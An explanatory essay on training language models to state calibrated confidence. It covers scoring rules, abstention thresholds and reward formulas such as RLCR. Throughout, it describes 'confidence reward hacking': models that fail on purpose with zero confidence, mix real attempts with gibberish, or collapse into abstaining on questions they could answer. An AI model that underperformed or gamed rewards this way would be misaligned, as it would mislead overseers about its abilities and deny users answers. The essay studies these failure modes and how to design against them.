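# How a model can satisfy a calibration objective by withholding confidence

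## How low confidence can satisfy a calibration objective

Language models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and readers usually can't tell them apart. One remedy is to have the model attach a probability to each answer and to train it until the probabilities match how often its answers are right. Developers do this with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice questions, a program gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and gives "I don't know" no more than an error. Newer methods therefore add a reliability penalty, a term that lowers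 the reward for confidence the model's results don't support, or for a wrong answer compared with "I don't know".

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes reward hacking as pursuing a strategy that scores highly on some measure but isn't what anyone intended. It can happen because the measure is only a proxy for what the developers care about, much as passing unit tests is a proxy for working code. A reliability penalty is also a proxy, in this case for how well users know when to trust the model, and it can shrink without users knowing this any better.

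### Confidence and how to score it

Confidence here means the probability that an answer is correct, whether the model writes it after the answer or someone reads it from the model's internal probabilities. Most of the training methods discussed here use the written number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that the model produces this number in the same generation as the answer, and that obtaining it requires no access to the model's internals.

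A model is calibrated when confidence and outcome agree: of the answers to which it attaches 70%, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. The common yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

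ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect. ECE is useful only for a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot be right 70% of the time.

The Brier score does work answer by answer. Write c for the stated confidence and z for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is (c − z)², averaged over all answers, and lower is better. Used as a reward, it carries a minus sign. Suppose the true chance of being right is p. Then the expected score is

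p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's choice of c affects only the first term on the right, which vanishes when c = p, so the model scores best by stating the true probability. Any score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a right answer by −log c and a wrong one by −log(1 − c), is also proper.

### Three models and a thousand questions

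Take three models and put the same 1,000 questions to each.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.3 on every question | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 300 | 0.6 on 400 questions (240 right), 0.1 on 600 (60 right) | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 on every question, with the answer "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, where 30% are right and the average confidence is 0.3, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. Each of its 300 right answers adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to its Brier total, and each of its 700 wrong answers adds 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 147 + 63 = 210, or 0.21 per question. Model B's answers fall into two bins, and its confidence matches its accuracy in both. Its 400 more confident answers add 96 and the other 600 add 54, for a total of 150, or 0.15 per question.

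Models A and B get the same number of answers right, but B is far more useful. Someone who keeps only the answers to which B assigns 0.6 confidence gets a set that is right 60% of the time, while A's confidence gives no basis for picking one answer over another. B has better discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and which ECE does not measure. On AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, A scores 0.5, which is chance, and B scores about 0.79.

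Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have known for some time that a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence says nothing about which answers are right. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, describes an intentionally absurd procedure that replaces the top probability of every prediction with the classifier's average accuracy. The classifier's accuracy stays the same and its expected calibration error (ECE) drops to zero, but its confidence no longer carries any information about particular cases. *Beyond ECE* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which confidence is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The ECE is also zero in this case, so it can't distinguish the most informative confidence possible from the least informative.

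Ordinary calibration methods can also move a model in model A's direction. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) examined methods that rescale a model's confidence after training and found that they tended to lower it on all questions alike. This improved ECE because average confidence moved closer to average accuracy. Most models are overconfident, and lowering their confidence across the board is an easy way to improve their calibration scores.

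The Brier score distinguishes A from B, but it gives the best score in the table to C, which answers nothing. The reason is the term p(1 − p), the penalty that remains for an honest model because it doesn't know whether it will be right. This penalty is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.3, 0.09 at 0.1, and zero at 0 or 1. Brier devised his score in 1950 to check weather forecasts, and a forecaster cannot change the weather to suit the forecast. But a language model produces both the forecast and the event, so it can push p to 0 on any question by writing something certain to be wrong. Pushing p to 1 would score just as well, but requires knowing the answer.

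In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model very close to model C. They rewarded Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, with the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on four sets of mathematics and reading questions. The logarithmic score gave the same result. When trained on correctness alone, the same model correctly answered 95% of the easy questions in one of those sets. Training with rewards that allow this strategy could leave the model replying "Unknown" with confidence 0.

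### From rewards to updates

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of outputs and computes the reward of each. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the words in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

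Suppose that the reward is the negative Brier score and that the model produces four outputs to one question.

| Sampled output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.70 |
| Right answer, confidence 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.28 |
| Wrong answer, confidence 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.65 |
| "Unknown", confidence 0 | 0 | +0.77 |

The update makes the overconfident error less likely, as it should. But it favours "Unknown" most, and it favours even the hesitant wrong answer over the right one. Tan and colleagues trained this model with a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, but the order of the four responses is the same either way. Over thousands of questions, the model drifts towards C, although the reward never favoured a false report of confidence.

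The algorithm calculates each output's advantage relative to its group, so if all the outputs for a question receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. The algorithm also learns only from the outputs it samples, so it can't reward a confidence value that the model never produces.

### When abstaining pays

Instead of asking for a number, a developer can let the model abstain, that is, decline to answer, and set a price on errors. The share of questions that the model does answer is its coverage. A common rule pays +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With a chance p of being right, an answer earns on average

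p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

An abstention earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p(1 + λ) exceeds λ, which is to say if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

Chow's threshold is the confidence above which a model scores better by answering than by abstaining. It equals λ/(1 + λ), where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and about 0.82 when λ = 4.5. With no penalty it is 0, and the model does best to guess at everything. A developer can also start from the threshold t and solve for the penalty, λ = t/(1 − t). For example, a model that should answer only when it is 90% sure needs a penalty of 9.

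The name comes from pattern recognition, where Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a machine that may reject an input it cannot classify safely, and related the errors avoided to the inputs rejected. Later work usually states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller penalty k for a rejection, so the machine should classify only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − k. The two versions agree when k = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 corresponds to a rejection penalty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the machine does not need precise probability estimates. At that threshold, it answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Abstention thus conveys less than a stated confidence, because it tells the user only which side of the threshold the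 model placed the question on.

Model B has a 0.6 chance of being right on 400 of its questions and a 0.1 chance on the other 600. With λ = 1, answering everything scores 300 − 700 = −400 points, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the 400 better questions scores 240 − 160 = 80. The best policy therefore has a coverage of 40%, but a model that starts out answering everything can gain 400 of the 480 available points by refusing everything. With λ = 4.5, even the better questions lose points (240 − 720 = −480), so the best policy is to refuse every question. Whether refusing everything indicates a training failure therefore depends on whether the model had any answers whose chance of being right was above the threshold.

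### Behaviours that resemble one another

A model that assigns 0.3 confidence to every answer, a model that fails and reports zero confidence, and a model that refuses every question may all appear modest and unlikely to overclaim. These behaviors have different causes, so fixing one won't necessarily fix the others.

Model A's confidence is uninformative. The model still answers questions and its accuracy is intact, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be correct. The uniform figure need not be low, since a model that is right nine times in ten and always says 0.9 has the same defect. Wang and colleagues found a partial version of this when they trained Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score. ECE fell during training but discrimination did not improve, and the model mostly used a few confidence values.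 Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that trained models state a handful of values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. Confidence in these cases is coarse rather than constant, but it partly resembles A's. If A could have told its questions apart as B does, a Brier reward would have given it 0.06 more per question for doing so. The reward alone therefore does not explain why a model would stay like A.

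C scores better with a certain failure and low confidence than with an honest attempt, so it answers wrongly, or declines where the grader counts that as wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The failure can be called deliberate in the limited sense that training steered the model away from a better answer it could have given, but this implies nothing about intentions. The case is awkward because C accurately reports zero confidence in answers that have zero chance of being right, so no check of its honesty about those answers would find a fault.

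A model under the +1, −λ, 0 rule can also say "I don't know" for another reason. The grader does not count an abstention as an error, so the model gains by avoiding a penalty and need not make a forecast. If it abstains on every question, it leaves no answers whose calibration can be measured. The rule prescribes abstaining on everything if the model truly has no answer above Chow's threshold. Training fails when it causes abstention collapse, in which the model abstains on questions it can answer accurately enough to raise its expected score. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, observed this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve.

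Real underconfidence is easy to confuse with what A, B and C do. Imagine a model D that gets 600 of the 1,000 questions right and states a confidence of 0.3 each time. Its accuracy exceeds its stated confidence by 0.3. Tan and colleagues call this difference calibration bias, which is positive for underconfident models and zero for A, B and C. D's ECE is also 0.3, and its Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.24 if it had stated 0.6 each time. A calibration reward therefore discourages D's underconfidence, whereas ECE does not penalize A, and neither ECE nor the Brier score penalizes C.

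The distinction between A and D is less clear than the averages suggest. Suppose A gives exactly the same answers as B. A's stated confidence of 0.3 is then too low by 0.3 on the 400 questions where those answers are right 60% of the time, and too high by 0.2 on the other 600. The two errors cancel (400 × 0.3 = 600 × 0.2), so a model that is underconfident about the questions it handles best can still show no bias and no calibration error overall. Its underconfidence shows up only if the questions are sorted by something other than the model's stated confidence.

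## The case for penalising unjustified confidence

The scoring that reliability penalties replace is also flawed, because it rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper compares such plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, to a student's bluffs in an exam that takes no marks off for errors.

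If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, errors carry no penalty, so Chow's threshold is 0 and abstaining is never the best choice. Even guessing a day of the year at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate whole conversations, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

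*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example using two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

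On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it is wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. Both models were then told that only right answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Under ordinary scoring, abstaining when unsure had lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by nearly six points.

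### Stating the price of an error

The remedy is to tell the model how errors are penalised. The test instructions would tell it to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and it would lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent form, in which an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this form to the first.

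Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because a model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one when it is low, so no imperfect model is best at every penalty. If the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t, the threshold set by the penalty. They call this behavioural calibration, and anyone can check it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence alongside the many that reward guessing.

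To compare scoring by accuracy alone with scoring that penalises errors, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With a penalty of 1 per error, however, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

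When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero deserves some caution because the authors used a different procedure there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The experiment also didn't train any model. It supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much of today's overconfidence those scores have caused.

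### Where the overconfidence comes from

Some errors arise in pretraining, before any reward is applied. The model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, and many facts in that text follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a model that has fitted its training text well will produce falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training is supposed to remove these errors, but there is evidence that it can make the model's confidence less well calibrated.

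The older evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, the reward model, learns from people's choices between answers and then scores the outputs of the model in training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested how reward models rate existing answers with random confidence scores attached. One of them, ArmoRM, rated two copies of the same good answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. It rated the confident copy higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. With bad answers, it did so in 2,598 of 2,972. When the bad answer had the high confidence score and the good answer the low one, ArmoRM rated the bad answer higher in 1,754 of 2,952 pairs, compared with 231 of 2,968 when neither had a confidence score.

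A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, showed a much weaker preference for the confident copy of a good answer, favouring it by 1,780 to 1,205. Leng and colleagues also compared two models with their versions from before this kind of training, and found that stated confidence had gone from widely spread to concentrated at the top of the scale. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and their rewards came from human preferences. A program that checks answers against a key doesn't reward confident wording, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to training on correctness.

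Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that rewards for correctness have a similar effect by another route. They read confidence from the model's internal probabilities, and the point is easiest to see with a yes-or-no question. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, "yes" is right 70% of the time, and let π be the probability the model gives to "yes". In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, it minimises

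−0.7 log π − 0.3 log(1 − π),

which is lowest at π = 0.7. The model's probability ends up equal to the true frequency. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the expected value

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π,

which keeps rising until π = 1. The best policy under this reward is to say "yes" every time, and the probability then no longer carries the information that "yes" fails in three cases out of ten. If "yes" were right 40% of the time, the same reward would push π to 0. Anything above one half goes to certainty, and anything below it goes to zero.

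Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in both ways on seven question sets. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its confidence. They trained these self-assessments too, so the calculation applies to them. The figures below are averages over the seven sets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
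| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO with a correctness reward | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell slightly in these averages, which they attribute to the gain in accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, and they have no measurement from before that training. The supervised model also practised self-assessment on the same kinds of questions it was later tested on. The table therefore shows that supervised training can repair calibration on familiar tasks, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the damage.

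How confidence varied with accuracy is better evidence. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After GRPO, on trivia questions without reference documents, one group was right 44% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.011, while the next was right 67% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.959. That is close to the jump at one half that the calculation predicts. Confidence in the lower groups was far too low, so "overconfidence" describes only part of the result. On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the error was overconfidence. One group of answers to commonsense questions was right 54% of the time and had an average confidence of 1.000.

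Confidence this extreme is of little use for decisions. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of cases that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the share rose from under 2% to over 83%, so whoever sets the threshold can choose how careful the system is.

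### Scores when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs a large test with a penalty of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, under an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is

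100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so an error costs as much as a right answer earns and the threshold is one half. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, yet when GPT-5 failed to give a right answer it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, although it answered only 36% correctly.

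Scores have since risen a great deal. As of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise since 2025.

The leaders reach these scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. It declines, or gives a partly correct answer, on only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer in 11% of the cases where it lacks a right one, which, with its score of 54, works out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon leads because it abstains more, and would rank behind Fable on accuracy alone. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, giving a wrong answer in only 4% of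 the cases where it lacks a right one, but its score is not among the top three, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly.

### Silence as the right answer

A model could do well on such a test by answering nothing. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among their 36, but they reply that this is rare in practice, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest 65%. However, developers had trained those models before the test existed. The test now counts for more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine evaluations behind the company's headline ranking, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. A score of 0 is also now far below the leaders' scores, so a developer who wants to top the table needs a model that answers questions.

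The more basic reply is that declining to answer is sometimes correct. Some questions cannot be answered, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, concludes from this that accuracy will never reach 100%. It adds that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can abstain. On this view, a model that declines a question when its confidence is below the threshold has done what the user needed, and low coverage may only mean that the questions were hard or the stakes high.

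How much caution is right depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The choice of penalty greatly affects the October scores. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Carbon by about nine points. With a penalty of 9 per error and the same answers, Carbon would still score above zero, but Fable 5.1 would score around −130. No single penalty suits both the acronym and the lift, which is why advocates want the penalty stated each time. They concede that people rarely attach a threshold to their questions in ordinary use, so a deployed model would often have to judge the stakes itself.

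Kalai and colleagues also recognise that a calibration score can reward failure, and they mention a model that behaves like model C. They therefore prefer to score the decision to answer. Under such a rule, a rational agent can always abstain for a score of zero, so its expected score is never negative.

The four leading models in their experiment did not behave like this agent. At penalties of 3 and 9, with the scoring stated in the prompt and no safeguard, all four scored below zero and would have done better to refuse every question. An advocate can take this as a reason to use the penalty in training. Che and colleagues list several projects that already use it as a reward, and they also accept the proof for a rational agent. But the proof compares the scores of finished policies, while training changes a network step by step, based on the answers it samples, and each change affects parameters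 that many questions share. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a network trained this way learns to abstain only when its confidence is below the threshold, or also on questions it could have answered.

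## The view that the reward formula is at fault

Damani et al. and Tan et al. explain confidence reward hacking by comparing finished policies. This comparison can show what training rewards, though it may not show how training proceeds. On this view, if a formula gives its highest expected reward to wrong answers with zero confidence, a model trained on it will learn to give such answers, and the developer has to change the formula. The view is appealing partly because anyone can check a formula on paper before training a model with it.

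The check compares two ways of handling a question that the model has a chance p of answering correctly. The model can make an honest effort, giving the best answer it can find and stating a confidence of p, or it can fail deliberately, giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. As seen with model C, the Brier score alone favours deliberate failure, which avoids the average penalty of p(1 − p) for honest effort.

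In 2025, Damani and colleagues discussed two earlier methods that trained models on calibration alone, one with the Brier score and one with a clipped version of the logarithmic score. They warned that models trained this way, particularly larger ones, might learn to be wrong on purpose. According to Tan and colleagues, Damani and colleagues did not show that this happens when a model learns correctness and calibration together on ordinary datasets. Tan and colleagues showed it in their own training runs a year later.

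### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which adds the usual correctness reward to the Brier score. With z for the outcome and c for the stated confidence, the reward is

z − (c − z)².

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². For a model with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

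p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

They prove a theorem with two parts, and both follow from this expression. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when c = p, since only the last term depends on c. Among answers given with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right, because p² increases with p. The calibration term therefore gives the model no reason to prefer a worse answer. Deliberate failure still earns 0, but an honest attempt now has an expected reward of p², which is more than 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

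This reward ranks the three models from the first section sensibly. B earns an average of 0.15 per question, A earns 0.09 and C earns 0, where each average is the model's accuracy minus its Brier score. The ranking of the four sampled outputs from that section also changes. The right answer with confidence 0.6 now earns 0.84 and has an advantage of +1.44, while "Unknown" with confidence 0, previously the most favoured output, has an advantage of almost zero.

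Damani and colleagues add that the theorem does not hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, a right answer scores 1 + log c and a wrong one scores log(1 − c). At a confidence of 0.01, a right answer scores −3.6 and a wrong one scores −0.01. A model that states a very low confidence therefore does better by making sure that its answer is wrong.

The problem is that a calibration term can penalize a right answer more than a wrong one given with the same confidence c. Under the Brier score, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is always enough to offset it. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is log((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward can always offset it. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded calibration term and a correctness reward large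 enough to offset the difference.

### A test for any formula

RLCR adds the same correctness reward whatever the confidence. Tan and colleagues drop this restriction and consider every formula that gives a right answer f(c) and a wrong answer g(c). The expected reward is then

E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They call such a formula non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f(c) rises with confidence and g(c) falls.
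- Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, E(p, p), rises with p.

In the weak version of these conditions, f and E(p, p) may stay flat but not fall, g may stay flat but not rise, and an honest report may tie with other reports. The ordinary correctness reward of 1 or 0 is weakly non-hackable because it gives the model no reason to fail on purpose, but it also gives no reason to state an honest confidence. Tan and colleagues prove in an appendix that proper scoring implies interpretability, so a reward that meets the other two conditions meets all three.

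Their Theorem 1 turns the conditions into something a developer can check with a little calculus. A formula is weakly non-hackable for all chances above some value a if and only if

h(c) = f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c exists, h(c) ≤ 0 for every c, and f(a⁺) ≥ g(a⁺),

where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g, and a⁺ means a confidence just above a. If h(c) is always below 0, the formula is strictly non-hackable.

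The equation for h follows from requiring that honest reports be optimal. If the model slightly raises its stated confidence c, its reward rises at rate f′(c) when it is right and falls at rate −g′(c) when it is wrong. At the honest report these effects must cancel on average, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, and rearranging this gives the two equal ratios. Requiring h to be negative or zero ensures that the honest report maximizes the expected reward rather than minimizing it.

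The last inequality concerns effort. If an honest model becomes slightly more likely to be right, a few of its wrong answers become right at about the same stated confidence, so its expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence. A developer therefore only needs to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at that confidence.

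For RLCR, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so both ratios equal −2 and honesty is the only optimum. At confidence 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so RLCR only just passes the effort check. A smaller correctness reward with the same Brier term would fail the check.

In practice, a model states confidence on a scale with a limited number of values, such as whole percentages. Tan and colleagues show that under a strictly non-hackable formula, the best value to state is always the one just above or just below the true chance. Rounding therefore can't explain why a model gives every question the same confidence.

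### Mixing real attempts with gibberish

Tan and colleagues justify the best-effort condition by describing what a model could do without it. Suppose a formula gives a higher expected reward to an honest model with a low chance q of being right than to an honest model with a higher chance p. The more capable model can then imitate the less capable one. It states q every time, makes a real attempt in a fraction q/p of cases, and writes gibberish in the rest. It is right with probability (q/p) × p = q, so its stated confidence is accurate and it gets the higher reward.

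If the reward depends only on the Brier score, a model that could be right half the time can lower its average penalty from 0.25 to 0.09 by stating a confidence of 0.1 and making a real attempt at only one question in five. It would pass a calibration check, and on these questions it would look just like a weaker, well-calibrated model.

Mixing is useful for the proof, but other ways of cheating score better. A model that states 0.5 on its real attempts and 0 on its gibberish would incur an average penalty of only 0.05 for the same mix, and one that always failed and stated 0 would incur none. This agrees with the "Unknown" answers at confidence 0 in Tan and colleagues' runs.

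A formula may also make honest effort the best choice on only some questions, and the model can then give up on the rest. Tan and colleagues point out that this fault is hard to notice because overall accuracy may still rise during training as the model improves on the questions it still attempts.

### Formulas that reward failure on hard questions

Their main examples give the calibration term a different weight or shape. Brier-k multiplies the Brier term by k and leaves the correctness reward at 1, so RLCR is Brier-1. For Brier-2, an honest model earns on average

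p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p = p(2p − 1).

When the Brier term has weight k = 2, the expected reward for an honest attempt is negative if the model's chance of being right, p, is below 1/2. Deliberate failure earns 0, so it is the better policy on those questions. For larger weights the cut-off is 1 − 1/k, which is 2/3 for k = 3 and approaches 1 as k increases.

Log-1 combines the same correctness reward with the logarithmic score. An honest model then earns

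p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p),

with natural logarithms. This reaches zero only at p ≈ 0.65, so the model would do better to fail even on questions that it gets right six times in ten.

| Chance of being right | Brier-1 (RLCR) | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
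| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The figures are the expected rewards of honest effort. Deliberate failure earns 0 under Brier-1 and Brier-2 and almost 0 under Log-1. Model B would therefore gain from failing selectively under Brier-2. With honest effort, it earns 0.12 on each of the 400 questions where it has a 0.6 chance of being right and −0.08 on each of the 600 where it has a 0.1 chance, for a total of 48 − 48 = 0. If it deliberately failed all 600 harder questions, it would earn 48 but lose 60 of its 300 right answers.

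The table also shows that the reward for honest effort first falls and then rises as questions get harder. Under Brier-2 its slope is 4p − 1, which is negative only below p = 1/4. If a model starts at p = 0.4 and its answers get slightly worse, with its confidence falling to match, its expected reward drops from −0.08 to about −0.11 at p = 0.35. The reward does not return to −0.08 until p reaches 0.1. Between 1/4 and 1/2, then, small losses of accuracy lower the reward even though complete failure would raise it. For Log-1 the slope changes sign at about 0.27.

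This dip protects only a model that never happens to produce an open refusal. Suppose the model keeps its 0.4 chance and its honest confidence on nine attempts in ten, and writes "Unknown" with confidence 0 on the tenth. Its average rises from −0.08 to −0.072, and every further "Unknown" raises it again.

Some developers may want a model to give up on questions where its chance of being right, p, is low, for example because a wrong guess would spread a falsehood. To build a formula for this, Tan and colleagues take a non-hackable one and subtract its values at a chosen confidence t, so that a right answer earns f(c) − f(t) and a wrong one earns g(c) − g(t). Applied to RLCR, this gives honest effort an expected reward of (p − t)² and a refusal with zero confidence t². Trying therefore earns more only if p is above 2t, although Tan and colleagues present t itself as the level below which abstaining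 is better. At t, the expected reward for honest effort only stops falling and starts to rise as p increases. A developer who wanted a cut-off of 0.5 would have to choose t = 0.25, and the result would have the same incentives as Brier-2.

### Why clipping can make a logarithmic reward safe

The logarithmic score causes trouble because a right answer at very low confidence can lose an unlimited amount. Clipping removes this possibility by setting a floor ε and a ceiling 1 − ε for confidence. At the floor, a right answer under Log-k earns 1 + k log ε and a wrong one earns k log(1 − ε). By Theorem 1, the formula is safe if the right answer still earns at least as much, which means that

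k × log((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ 1.

Tan and colleagues had their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a confidence between 1/202 and 201/202. They chose k = 1/log 202, or about 0.19. At the lowest confidence, a right answer scores exactly 0 and a wrong one about −0.001, so a model gains nothing by failing on purpose.

The same floor would not fix Log-1, under which a right answer at the lowest confidence would earn −4.3. With k = 1, the floor would have to be about 0.27, which would prevent the model from expressing serious doubt. Clipping therefore works only if the weight on the logarithmic term is small enough. It doesn't work without a correctness reward, because at any floor below one half, a right answer at the lowest confidence would still earn less than a wrong one.

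### A penalty that makes low confidence dishonest

All the formulas so far give the model a reason to state its true chance, and the trouble is that some make it profitable to lower that chance. Other penalties fail at the first step, because the best confidence to report isn't the true one. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes one of these in an appendix, as a way to stop a model from becoming overconfident during reinforcement learning. It is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome,

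|c − z|.

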